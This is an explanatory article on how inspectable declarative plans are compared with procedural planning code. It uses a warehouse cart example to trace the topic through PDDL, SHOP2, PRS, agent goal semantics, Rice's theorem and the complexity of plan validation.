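# Declarative plans and procedural planning code: which can be inspected, and why it matters for automated systems

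## What is the difference between a declarative plan and procedural planning code?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Its uses now include manufacturing, space and deep-sea exploration, medical treatment and military operations, according to Goldman and Kuter (2019), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning in Common Lisp*.

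The designers of a planning system can represent its knowledge of what to do declaratively or procedurally. A declarative representation is data that describes actions, conditions, goals or steps, and that several programs can read and reason about. A procedural representation is a set of instructions to be run. The choice affects inspectability, which is how much someone other than the author can learn from the representation about what the system will do, and why, without running it.

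### One delivery, written twice

A cart and a parcel stand in bay A of a warehouse. A closed door separates bay A from bay B, and the parcel has to reach bay B. Each of the four available actions has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which the action makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| load | cart at A, parcel at A | parcel on cart, no longer at A |
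| open-door | door closed | door open, no longer closed |
| move | cart at A, door open | cart at B, no longer at A |
| unload | parcel on cart, cart at B | parcel at B, no longer on cart |

The plan is (load, open-door, move, unload). Anyone can check it against the table by hand, and can also work out facts the table does not list. For example, loading and opening the door can happen in either order, but moving before loading is a mistake that cannot be undone, because no action brings the cart back.

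Here is the same job as a Python function.

```python
from datetime import datetime

def deliver(cart, parcel, door):
    cart.load(parcel)
    if datetime.now().hour < 18:
        door.open()
        cart.move("B")
        cart.unload(parcel)
```

Before 6 p.m., this function produces the same four actions in the same order. After 6 p.m., it loads the parcel and stops without an error message, and the parcel stays on the cart in bay A overnight. Perhaps a guard locks the door at six and the programmer knew it. The rule appears only in the function, and a manager who watched a month of daytime deliveries would have no reason to suspect it.

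A Python programmer who opens this function will spot the condition in seconds. Working programs are longer, though, and the same test could be three function calls down, in a library that another team maintains. The reader would then have to suspect that the test exists before looking for it.

### The parts of a planning problem

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as cart at A, parcel at A and door closed. The cart has two possible positions, the parcel has three (bay A, bay B or on the cart), and the door can be open or closed, which gives twelve states. A goal is a condition that the final state must meet. The goal "parcel at B" is met in four of the twelve states.

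Aiello and Georgievski define a state model with five components, (S, s₀, S_G, A, δ). S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, S_G the set of goal states and A a finite set of actions. The transition function δ takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or nothing if the action is not applicable in that state. The simplest plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads through δ from s₀ to a state in S_G. More complex plans may branch, loop or leave some actions unordered.

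Nobody writes out δ state by state for a problem of any size. Aiello and Georgievski give a freight example with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the single action of loading a truck already has 45 million possible instances. The usual remedy is to treat a state as a set of simple statements and an action as three sets: preconditions Prec, positive effects Eff⁺ and negative effects Eff⁻. Barták, Dovier and Zhou (2015), in *On modeling planning problems in tabled logic programming*, state the rule this way, with δ written here for their transition function: action a is applicable in state s if Prec(a) ⊆ s, and then

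δ(s, a) = (s \ Eff⁻(a)) ∪ Eff⁺(a).

Whatever the action does not mention stays as it was. For the cart, the rule gives this run:

- start: {cart at A, parcel at A, door closed}
- after load: {cart at A, parcel on cart, door closed}
- after open-door: {cart at A, parcel on cart, door open}
- after move: {cart at B, parcel on cart, door open}
- after unload: {cart at B, parcel at B, door open}

So checking this plan takes four subset tests, four updates and a final check that the goal holds. The table that makes this possible is a domain model, which describes what actions exist, when each can be done and what each changes. The same domain model can be used for many problems, each with its own initial state and goal.

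The arithmetic is this easy because classical planning, the basic form of the subject, makes strong assumptions. The planner has complete knowledge of the state, every action has exactly one outcome, nothing changes except through the listed actions, and time is not represented explicitly. A modeller therefore cannot give the cart's planner a clock, but can add a statement such as "before closing time" to the preconditions of open-door and include it in the initial state only when it is true. A planner that starts at seven in the evening will then report that no plan exists, before the cart has lifted anything. One that starts at 17:59 will still return a plan, even though the guard is about to make it unworkable.

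The planner produces a plan, and the executor carries it out and leaves a trace, which is a record of what the agent did. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) distinguishes the models each uses. Planning uses descriptive models, which predict what actions will do but leave out how to do them. Acting needs operational models, which describe how to perform an action, including any loops, sensing and recovery required. In Nau's example of a service robot, opening a door involves identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it and pulling, with monitoring throughout. The table has one line for all of this. Leaving out the detail is sometimes harmless, as in Nau's example of a warehouse much like the one above, where robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor and engineers have arranged the surroundings to make each action predictable.

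### Model, plan and search

In a planning system, the domain model, the plan and the method that finds the plan can each be declared or coded, more or less independently. Calling the system declarative therefore doesn't make clear which of these is declared.

The standard notation for declaring a domain model is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (*PDDL*, 1998) designed it for a planning competition and meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, that is, which actions are possible and what their effects are. They left out "advice", meaning hints about which action to use for which goal, and admitted that this gave the language an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". In PDDL the cart's move looks like this.

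```
(:action move
   :parameters ()
   :precondition (and (cart-at-A) (door-open))
   :effect (and (cart-at-B) (not (cart-at-A))))
```

A typical PDDL planner is an ordinary program that takes a declared model, uses code to search for a plan, and returns that plan in declarative form. In Nau's (2021) *GTPyhop*, users define actions and ways of accomplishing tasks in Python, but the output is still a plain sequence of actions. A supervisor can easily read today's plan, but has to read Python to find out what the system would do tomorrow. Barták and colleagues use Picat, a general-purpose logic language, and keep the model separate from the search algorithm, although an action's preconditions can include any Picat call. *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning* presents a way to declare three kinds of search advice (temporal, procedural and hierarchical) as logic programs. The function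 `deliver` does not separate the model, search and plan, and there is no search to inspect because the programmer did it beforehand.

### From a list of steps to a trained network

The main forms of representation fall on a rough scale, from those a stranger can understand by reading them to those a reader can learn little about without running them.

An action sequence is the easiest to read. It has no branches, so its four action names describe all of the intended behaviour, but they do not explain why any step is there. A PDDL model gives those reasons but contains no plan, though a planner, or a person with enough time, can derive one from it.

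Scripts come from research on how people understand stories. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, defines a script as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". The restaurant script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and exiting), and someone who knows it can infer that the customer sat down even if the story doesn't mention it. Scripts can branch, since a customer may pay the cashier or the waitress, but the branches meet again at crucial points such as eating and paying. Schank uses a hungry bear to distinguish scripts from plans. A bear that has always lived in the same forest follows a script by going to its usual bees' nest, while a bear new to the woods has to make a plan from general knowledge about finding things, getting near them and taking them. A script is readable because it is familiar, but it offers little help when events depart from it.

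A hierarchical task network, or HTN, describes how to break large tasks into smaller ones. Its author writes methods, each for breaking down one task, and the planner applies them repeatedly until only directly executable actions remain. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) lists scalability, interpretability and reuse of knowledge among the advantages, and gives the main drawback as the need for experts to define the tasks, methods and rules by hand.

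Further along are restricted plan languages, which are small and leave out constructs that would make checking hard. NASA's PLEXIL is one. *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)* (Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues, 2006) describes a rover plan with control flow. The rover drives until its target comes into view or until time 10. If the drive timed out, it takes a picture with the navigation camera, and if the target is in view, it uses the panoramic camera. Whenever the temperature falls below zero, a heater comes on. This plan depends on a clock, as `deliver` does, but a PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes with labelled places for start conditions, end conditions and the like, so a reader or a checking program can look for the time limit in those places.

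General-purpose code, such as Python, Java or Lisp, can express any computation and has no such labelled places. It is harder to analyse, for reasons that complexity theory makes exact. A trained neural network is at the far end of the scale. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of values adjusted during training. Nobody wrote a step for opening the door, and if the network has a plan, no line of text corresponds to it. Many language-model agents combine such a network with a written workflow, so they occupy two places on the scale.

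### SHOP, a planner on the boundary

The order of the scale is open to doubt, as the planner SHOP shows. SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner) and its successor SHOP2 are HTN planners from the University of Maryland, and people who know them well have classified them in opposite ways.

On one view, the user supplies a model. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes a planning engine that stays the same across domains, while the domain description changes. That description consists of operators (which closely resemble PDDL actions), methods for breaking up tasks, and axioms for inferring facts. For example, an axiom can state that an aircraft has enough fuel if its tank holds at least the burn rate times the distance. The abstract of *SHOP* can therefore call the system "domain-independent".

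On the other view, the user writes a program. A tutorial slide headed *Full procedural control* describes SHOP as a high-level programming language in which users code their own planner, and the engine as an interpreter for that language. It adds, "Not declarative (?)". *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) is milder, saying that SHOP performs well "at the expense of providing well-written and possibly algorithmic-like domain knowledge". Goldman and Kuter, who maintain a later version of SHOP, write about making it easier to "program" and list the ability to call arbitrary Lisp code among its advantages.

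The details support both descriptions. A SHOP2 method can list several preconditions, each with its own subtasks, and Nau and colleagues themselves compare the result to an if-then-else. For the cart, the method would be: if the door is open, then load, move, unload; otherwise load, open-door, move, unload. That is close to a Python function. But the engine still tests the preconditions of every operator and can back up to try another method when one fails, and a separate program could list every method that involves the door. However, SHOP2 also allows preconditions to call external functions, which can hide rules from inspection. In the 2002 planning competition, its developers used such a call to reach a library for shortest paths, which was harmless. An author could as easily call a function that reads the clock, and the six o'clock rule would again be hidden, this time inside what looks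 like a declarative model. HTN planning is also Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a general-purpose language can.

Perhaps the label "declarative" or "procedural" matters less than it seems. SHOP2's operators are data, its methods are written as data but largely work as a program, and its external functions are code, so anyone inspecting a SHOP2 domain has to consider each part separately. Users had good reason to accept this, because SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 problems it attempted in that competition, more than any other entrant.

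### What people inspect a plan for

People inspect automated systems for at least four purposes, and a representation that serves one of them may do little for another.

The warehouse manager wants to predict whether a parcel will reach bay B tonight. Estlin and colleagues designed PLEXIL to be deterministic given the same sequence of measurements, so a plan and an assumed set of measurements together determine what the rover will do. `deliver` is deterministic in the same sense, but predicting its result requires knowing that the clock is one of its inputs, and its first line lists only a cart, a parcel and a door.

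Suppose an engineer has to diagnose a failure in which, at seven in the evening, the parcel is on the cart in bay A and the trace has a single entry, load. With a declared plan, the engineer can see at once that open-door should have come next but did not, and can narrow the search to that step. Code has no separate statement of what should have happened. Tools can help with this. SHOP2, for example, can print a message with the current state each time it enters or leaves a chosen method. Goldman and Kuter advise programmers to assume that their code will break and to ask how other people will debug it.

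Inspection also helps assign responsibility. At the 2000 planning competition, SHOP's developers wrote their domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of them. SHOP returned incorrect plans for some problems, and the judges disqualified it from those two domains. The developers had a proof that the algorithm produces correct plans whenever the description is correct, so they could trace the fault to the descriptions rather than the engine. For SHOP2, they wrote a translator that turns PDDL operators into a correct starting point for a domain description. The rule that the cart's deliveries stop at six may have come from the programmer, the guard or an insurer. If the rule is a separate line in a model, a firm can record who approved it, whereas if it is a condition inside a function, the only name on record is usually that of whoever last edited the file.

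The remaining purpose is to change the system or reuse part of it elsewhere. Nau points out that deployed systems may need new models because the task changes, because different people have different preferences, or because an action has failed. If the warehouse hires a night guard, someone has to find every place where the six o'clock rule applies. If it buys a second cart from another maker, the table of actions may carry over unchanged, but `deliver` will run only if the new cart's software offers the same commands. Estlin and colleagues met this problem with spacecraft, whose execution systems depended so closely on the particular decision-making software around them that reuse was difficult and sharing information between systems was nearly impossible. Partly for that reason, they proposed PLEXIL as a common language between planners and executors.

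## Where did the argument against procedural planners come from?

The argument is slightly older than the field. McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense*, about seven years before researchers began work on the wheeled robot. A user would type in statements in formal logic, and the program would deduce their immediate consequences and carry out any that were instructions. The user could change the program's behaviour by adding new statements, and would need to know very little about how it worked or what it already contained.

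McCarthy had in mind the limits of programs such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player. It improved with practice by adjusting the weights of features of a position, but only in ways that Samuel had anticipated. It could not have discovered the principle of the opposition, an abstract piece of checkers strategy. McCarthy thought that a machine would discover an abstraction only if it could represent that abstraction simply, and that a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it. Earlier theorem provers also worked on formulas, but their programmers had put the heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, into the code. McCarthy wanted to declare the heuristics too. Nearly forty years later, the designers of PDDL deliberately left such heuristics out.

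He listed advantages on both sides. Imperative sentences lay out a procedure in advance, so a machine carries them out faster, and they don't require it to have previous knowledge. Declarative sentences can draw on previous knowledge, and they have logical consequences. Their meaning depends less on their order, which makes it easier to add afterthoughts. Their effect also depends less on the state of the system, so the instructor needs to know less about it.

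These points concern efficiency, human understanding and analysis, so they call for different evidence. Timing tests can settle questions of speed until someone builds a faster machine or a better algorithm. Only experiments on people can measure how much an instructor needs to know. A proof may decide whether a program can derive the consequences of a description. A representation could do well on one of these points and badly on another.

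McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp to make experiments with the advice taker easier, according to *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I*. Lisp is also the language whose function calls can hide rules inside a SHOP2 domain description.

### The procedural reply

About ten years later, Carl Hewitt at MIT designed PLANNER, a language for writing knowledge as small procedures. Wilks, in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (1974), called it an expression of the slogan "meanings are procedures" and advised against examining the slogan's meaning too closely. In a notation like the one in Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), the warehouse delivery would look like this.

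```
(CONSEQUENT (P) (AT-B ?P)
   (GOAL (ON-CART ?P))
   (GOAL (DOOR-OPEN))
   (GOAL (CART-AT-B))
   (GOAL (OFF-CART ?P)))
```

A PLANNER procedure for getting parcel P to bay B might get the parcel onto the cart, make sure the door is open, get the cart to B and take the parcel off. PLANNER indexes this procedure under the pattern of its result, AT-B, and tries it whenever that goal comes up. Other parts of the program don't call it by name. If the procedure fails, PLANNER backs up and tries another with the same pattern. A programmer can also recommend which procedures to try. PLANNER searches all the possibilities if there are no recommendations, but behaves like any other programming language if they are specific.

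The procedure is easy to read, and it shows what McCarthy meant about order. If someone moves the CART-AT-B line to the top, the cart leaves without the parcel, whereas the four actions in the domain model's table can appear in any order.

Terry Winograd used PLANNER to write SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about toy blocks on a screen and moved them on request. In a dialogue that Wilks reproduces, the user asks SHRDLU when it picked up a certain pyramid, and it names the stacking job it was doing at the time. Asked why, it replies that it wanted to get rid of the pyramid. So a procedural system could explain its own actions, which is evidence against the view that procedures rule out explanation. SHRDLU could do this because parts of it were data, namely the record of actions and events that Winograd had it keep and the explicit patterns that represent goals in PLANNER procedures.

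Wilks doubted that SHRDLU's procedural definitions would carry over to other uses. SHRDLU defined "pick up" as a procedure for grasping a block and raising the hand, which would not help a program understand a sentence about someone picking up their bags from a platform and running for a train. Wilks thought the procedure captured one use of the verb but missed its sense. His objection is an early version of the complaint that procedural knowledge is hard to reuse, and it rests on an example rather than measurement.

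Others at MIT defended the procedural approach. Goldstein and Papert argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that intelligence depends on using large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways, rather than on a few general and uniform principles. By then Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system with a different design. Wilks remarked that nobody had criticised SHRDLU in print or shown it to be fundamentally wrong, and he attributed the change partly to fashion.

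### Winograd's middle way

Winograd gave his five lectures in Tokyo in March 1974. In them he treated formal logic and ordinary programs as opposite extremes, and compared them on efficiency, modularity, generality and naturalness.

Logic was modular and general, since each fact holds whatever else is in the system, but it was inefficient. A theorem prover had no good way to select the relevant facts, and Winograd estimated that doubling the number of facts squared the running time. Existing systems could handle fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten. Programs are more efficient because their code specifies what to do next. But changing one subroutine can break every other routine that uses it, and a program can do only what its author planned for.

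He was less definite about naturalness. He said it is much easier to state that all dogs are animals than to write a program that uses the fact effectively. This is also an argument from economy, because one sentence can serve every question about dogs, while a programmer has to provide for each use separately. But he thought the appeal of logical notation was a matter of taste, and that the people who found it natural usually had mathematical training.

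One of his examples is an imaginary program that prints the date at the top of a schedule. The program receives the date as a six-digit number and extracts the year, month and day by division and subtraction. Nothing in the code states that the number consists of three two-digit parts. A comment warns that the calendar function is invalid after 2001. That is more help than `deliver` provides, but only a human reader can use the warning, and the program would still print weekdays in 2002.

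Winograd still wanted to keep procedures, because some knowledge is about what to do. To find out what day 17 April 1974 was, most people look at a calendar. Without one, they may remember that 21 March was a Thursday and count forward by weeks. They can also work from general facts. The date is 27 days later, 27 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and six days after a Thursday is a Wednesday. Looking at a calendar is by far the quickest method, and it doesn't directly use the facts that explain why the answer is right.

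Winograd proposed storing both facts and procedures. He used "frame" to mean a collection of facts and procedures associated with one concept, such as "day". The facts form a static description, and whoever writes the frame attaches procedures for common jobs. If a procedure doesn't apply, the system can go back to the facts and use a more general method. Winograd acknowledged that he had not worked out the design in detail. It could help with inspection because people can check the facts and procedures against each other. For example, if the calendar gives Tuesday and the arithmetic gives Wednesday for the same date, there is an error in at least one of them.

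Scripts, which Roger Schank developed with the psychologist Robert Abelson, weaken the idea that knowledge of processes has to be procedural. Running a procedure for eating in a restaurant would order a meal, whereas the restaurant script only describes the sequence of events. Winograd described a similar approach, in which a program reads a story about a treasure hunt and fits each event into a stored general plot. A sequence of steps can therefore be data, as long as another program can use it.

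Barr and Davidson (1980), in *Representation of Knowledge*, defined a representation as data structures together with the procedures that interpret them. They compared a data structure without an interpreter to a book without a reader. They repeated the view that people find modular systems easier to understand, but admitted that there was no theory of knowledge representation and that nobody yet knew why some schemes suited certain tasks.

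By 1975 the dispute had a name, which appears in the title of Winograd's essay "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (Rapaport, 2001) begins its reading list with a philosophical paper, Gilbert Ryle's "Knowing How and Knowing That". Of the arguments so far, those about efficiency are the most dated, because a limit of a hundred facts has little bearing on present-day planners. The arguments about understanding rested on examples and on the authors' own experience of reading programs.

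### The Procedural Reasoning System

The procedural side had a better case in robotics. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) pointed out that most planners of the time worked out an entire course of action before doing anything, however urgent the situation. These planners' searches could take exponential time. Much of the information a plan needs also becomes available only as the plan is carried out. For example, someone driving to the airport waits until the junction to decide which lane to take.

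Georgeff and Lansky worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, and their answer was the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS. It has a database of beliefs (logical statements about the current situation), a set of goals, and a library of plans written in advance. Each plan has an invocation condition, which describes when the plan is useful, and a body, which is a graph of subgoals with branches and loops. The system's intentions are the plans it has chosen but not yet finished.

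They tested PRS on a robot called Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant in an imaginary space station. When the robot has to go to another room, PRS works roughly as follows.

1. The request adds a goal.
2. The interpreter compares the current goals and beliefs with the invocation conditions in the library and finds the plans that apply.
3. It chooses one, sometimes with the help of a plan about choosing plans, and makes it an intention.
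4. It carries out the next step of that plan, which usually sets a subgoal: work out a route, leave the room, follow the corridor.
5. Each new subgoal or belief sends it back to step 2.

If a warning light for one of the station's jets comes on while the robot is in the corridor, the robot forms a new belief that matches the invocation condition of a plan for jet failures. It interrupts its errand, diagnoses the fault and then resumes. In the test, a person simulated the failure from a keyboard, and the diagnosis followed real procedures for NASA's space shuttle. Flakey also found its way through hallways and stopped when something blocked its path completely. Georgeff and Lansky did not compare PRS with a rival planner on the same tasks, but their demonstration made it plausible that an agent can be quick by choosing among prepared procedures and working out the details only when they are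 needed.

PRS is only partly procedural. Its developers called the plans "declarative procedure specifications", and anyone can list the plans that respond to a jet failure by searching the invocation conditions. In the terms used for SHOP2, the plan library is data, but each plan's body works largely as a program.

### Why a readable plan was hard to verify

PRS and its successors became known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. Decades later, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan noted in *An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS* that PRS still had no formal operational semantics, which is a set of rules that define exactly what one step of each construct does. They wrote that this lack made it difficult to verify that PRS programs were correct.

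For a simple action, the rule is the transition function of classical planning, applied to what the agent believes. The rules for other constructs are less obvious. Suppose a PRS plan tells the cart to move to bay B while preserving the condition that the door is open, and the guard closes the door halfway through the move. PRS has a passive version of "preserve", under which the move fails, and an active version, under which PRS suspends the move, tries to reopen the door and then continues. A reader who sees only "move while the door is open" cannot tell which behaviour to expect. If the suspended task contains further tasks with conditions of their own, the rules must also specify what happens to those.

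Without such rules, only the interpreter's code defines exactly what a plan means. An engineer who wants to prove something about the plan has to study the interpreter first, and if a checking tool treats "preserve" differently from the interpreter, its proofs will be about a different plan from the one that runs. De Silva and colleagues supplied rules for a large part of PRS, leaving out features such as plans about plans. They also proved that even this part can express more than the plans of typical BDI languages, so tools for those languages could not simply be reused for PRS.

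The founders had not overlooked semantics, since *Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1986) gave both a declarative and an operational semantics for a formalism of this kind. The working system probably outgrew this semantics as its developers added features. *Balancing Formal and Practical Concerns in Agent Design* (Morley and Myers, 2004) described a general split between agent frameworks with a formal semantics and frameworks that could handle real-world problems, which had tended to give up formal grounding.

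SRI tried to close the gap with the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit, or SPARK, which Morley and Myers (2004) presented in *The SPARK Agent Framework*. SPARK kept the BDI design and gave it a well-defined formal semantics, which they intended to support validating procedures, synthesising new ones automatically and repairing faulty ones. All three depend on knowing what a procedure will do without running it. A repair program, for instance, has to predict whether its changed version would behave better than the original. SPARK was already in use in a personal assistant for an office manager, which shows that a practical agent can have a formal semantics. Morley and Myers claimed only that the semantics was meant to make these techniques possible, not that they had shown the techniques find faults.

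### Goals to do and goals to be

An engineer can work out from an exact semantics what a plan does, but not what it is for. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) observed that agent languages had concentrated on "goals-to-do", which are sets of procedures to run. A goal to be, by contrast, is a condition that should become true, such as "parcel at B".

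Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues acknowledged in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002) that practical systems had reasons to prefer procedural goals ("goals to do"). Running a stored procedure avoids lengthy deliberation in a fast-changing environment. It also stops an agent from adopting goals it has no means of achieving, such as making the rain stop.

But an agent that has only goals to do cannot check whether it has achieved a goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals interfere with each other. An agent whose goal is to run `deliver` will count an evening run as a success even though it leaves the parcel on the cart. Suppose the agent must also have the cart back in bay A by morning. A program that has only two function names cannot work out that these goals conflict, but one that has both conditions and the table of actions can,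 because no action brings the cart back.

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by way of a chair. When someone moves the chair, that plan fails, but the cat keeps its goal and sets off along a shelf instead. It happens to find food on the shelf and drops the second plan because it has met its goal. If someone had moved the food and left the chair alone, the cat would have completed its original plan but found no food on the table.

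Their remedy combines both kinds of goal in one construct, Goal(s, P, f), under which the agent tries to achieve condition s using the set of plans P and gives up if condition f becomes true. If s or f already holds, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from P and stops as soon as s or f becomes true. If the plan finishes and neither holds, the agent tries again. For the delivery, s would be "parcel at B", P would contain `deliver`, and f might be "parcel lost". The agent would no longer treat the delivery as finished when the cart was only loaded. With that f, however, it might keep calling `deliver` until morning, and only someone who knew about the six o'clock rule could write a better one.

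Later work suggests that the procedural style itself was not the obstacle. AgentSpeak is a language that captures the main features of systems like PRS. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge showed that programmers can build several types of declarative goal out of ordinary AgentSpeak plans. Thielscher gave the language a purely declarative semantics and proved it correct with respect to the standard operational one. But AgentSpeak is small and its semantics is fixed, so neither result extends to a planner whose plans may call any function in Python or Lisp.

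## Why is general-purpose code harder to analyse than a plan?

When a planner's plans may call any Python function, Rice's theorem limits what an algorithm can determine about them. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever stops or whether it gets a parcel to bay B, rather than its text, such as whether it contains an `if`. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that every such property is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

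### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1937 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a checker could read any program and always answer correctly whether running it would get the parcel to bay B. We could then write a program that runs any calculation `a` on any input `i`, followed by a delivery routine that works.

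```python
def t():
    a(i)               # some calculation that moves nothing
    simple_delivery()  # works at any hour
```

If `a(i)` halts, `t` goes on to deliver the parcel. If `a(i)` runs forever, the second line never starts and the parcel stays in bay A. The checker's answer about `t` therefore also settles whether `a(i)` halts, and the checker never has to run `t` to give it. Turing proved that no program can settle this for every `a` and `i`, so the checker cannot exist. For any other behavioural property, the second line would call a program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever and does nothing also has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

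The theorem rules out a single method that decides the question for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. The function `deliver` has no loops and one condition, and a few lines of reasoning show that it gets the parcel to bay B before 6 p.m. if the cart and the door work. Toolmakers can also write a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and a firm can refuse any program that lacks a proof or uses constructs outside a restricted language.

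A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state of the machine. One gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, which makes this method useless for most programs.

### Validating the cart plan

A plan validator is a program that checks whether a candidate plan solves a planning problem. For classical plans, it can be very short. The version below stores the state and the goal as sets of statements, and the model as the table of actions from the warehouse example.

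```python
def validate(plan, state, goal, model):
    for action in plan:
        pre, add, delete = model[action]
        if not pre <= state:
            return f"{action} fails, missing: {pre - state}"
        state = (state - delete) | add
    return "valid" if goal <= state else f"goal fails, missing: {goal - state}"
```

Here is the same check by hand for the original plan, this time with the preconditions at each step.

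| Action | Preconditions to look for | Do they hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | cart at A, parcel at A, door closed |
| load | cart at A, parcel at A | yes | cart at A, parcel on cart, door closed |
| open-door | door closed | yes | cart at A, parcel on cart, door open |
| move | cart at A, door open | yes | cart at B, parcel on cart, door open |
| unload | parcel on cart, cart at B | yes | cart at B, parcel at B, door open |

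The last state includes "parcel at B", so the plan is valid. If someone swaps open-door and move, the validator accepts load, then stops with "move fails, missing: door open". The message identifies the step and the missing precondition, which is usually enough to repair the plan.

The last state also includes "door open". The goal doesn't require the door to be shut, so the validator accepts the plan. If an insurer requires a closed door at the end of each delivery, an auditor can add "door closed" to the goal and run the validator again, and the plan will fail on the last line. The auditor can also test the states in between, for example to check that the door stays shut until the parcel is on the cart. The plan above meets that requirement, but the plan that opens the door before loading does not, although both deliver the parcel.

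Validating a plan requires no knowledge of how the planner works. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) says the main reason to trust a validated plan is that the validator should be simple software, which people can inspect more easily than the planner. The planner's search code can then stay in Python or Lisp. At the 2000 planning competition, a validator using the organisers' model would have rejected SHOP's faulty plans.

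Validators for full planning languages are much longer than `validate`, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) showed in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that existing ones had bugs. They precisely defined the meaning of a part of PDDL that allows "or", "not" and "implies" in preconditions, built an efficient validator for it, and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the validator follows that definition. The 2022 work did the same for plans whose actions take time.

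### The same question about `deliver`

An analyst who notices that `deliver` checks the clock can treat the hours before and after six as separate cases, but still has to find out which time zone the clock uses. Python's `datetime.now()` returns the local time of the computer that runs it. If that computer is set to UTC, a warehouse in Berlin will keep delivering until seven in winter and eight in summer, and a reader can't discover this from the function alone.

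The other calls raise similar questions. `door.open()` runs code in another file, which may start a motor and return at once, wait until a sensor detects that the door is open, or request permission from a server. The analyst has to read that code and everything it calls, down to the commands that drive a motor or the requests sent to another company's server.

Code with one condition and no loops is easy to analyse. The difficulty here is missing information about the clock, the door and the server. Rice's theorem becomes relevant if `door.open()` may run arbitrary code, for example if it keeps retrying until some other program gives a particular result. No tool can then handle every such function correctly, even with perfect information about the door.

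Neither difficulty arises in a classical domain model, because anything that affects an action has to appear as a statement in the state. For the same reason, the validator's answer is exact only for the model. It passes the cart plan even at seven in the evening, when the guard has locked the door, because the model has no statement about the time.

### What the questions cost

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size in the worst case. They usually consider a method practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve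 with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and most theorists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. The table covers problems without variables.

| Question | Kind of plan or program | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan solve the problem? | classical | polynomial time |
| | HTN, all tasks in a fixed order | polynomial time |
| | HTN, order partly open | NP-complete |
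| | branches on what the agent knows, no loops | Π₂ᵖ-complete (a class above NP) |
| | the same, with loops | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| Does any plan exist? | classical | PSPACE-complete |
| | HTN, all tasks in a fixed order | at most exponential time |
| | HTN in general | undecidable |
| Does this program behave in a given way? | general-purpose code | undecidable |

Lin, Olz and colleagues call the first entry obvious in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (2024), and mention that the widely used validator VAL relies on it. However, the time it takes is polynomial in the combined size of the problem and the plan, and some short problems have very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves.

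Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a classical plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects. The cart's four actions are within these limits. The warehouse problem is easy because it has only twelve states, but a problem with many more actions, each just as simple, can be intractable.

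Bylander's proof includes a method that uses little memory to check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another. A program tries every possible halfway state and applies the same check to each half. It stores only one halfway state at each of about log₂ N levels, but it may take an extremely long time. In practice, planners often do far better than the worst case and find plans in huge state spaces.

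Bylander also remarks that these results are the same whether the actions are written out or are available only through a function that returns the next state. Declaring the actions therefore does not by itself make the problem easier in the worst case.

### Why HTN plans are harder to verify

A classical plan only has to be executable and reach the goal. An HTN plan also has to result from breaking down the original tasks with the domain author's methods, which is hard to check. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that verification is NP-complete for very simple HTNs, even if the actions are already in an executable order.

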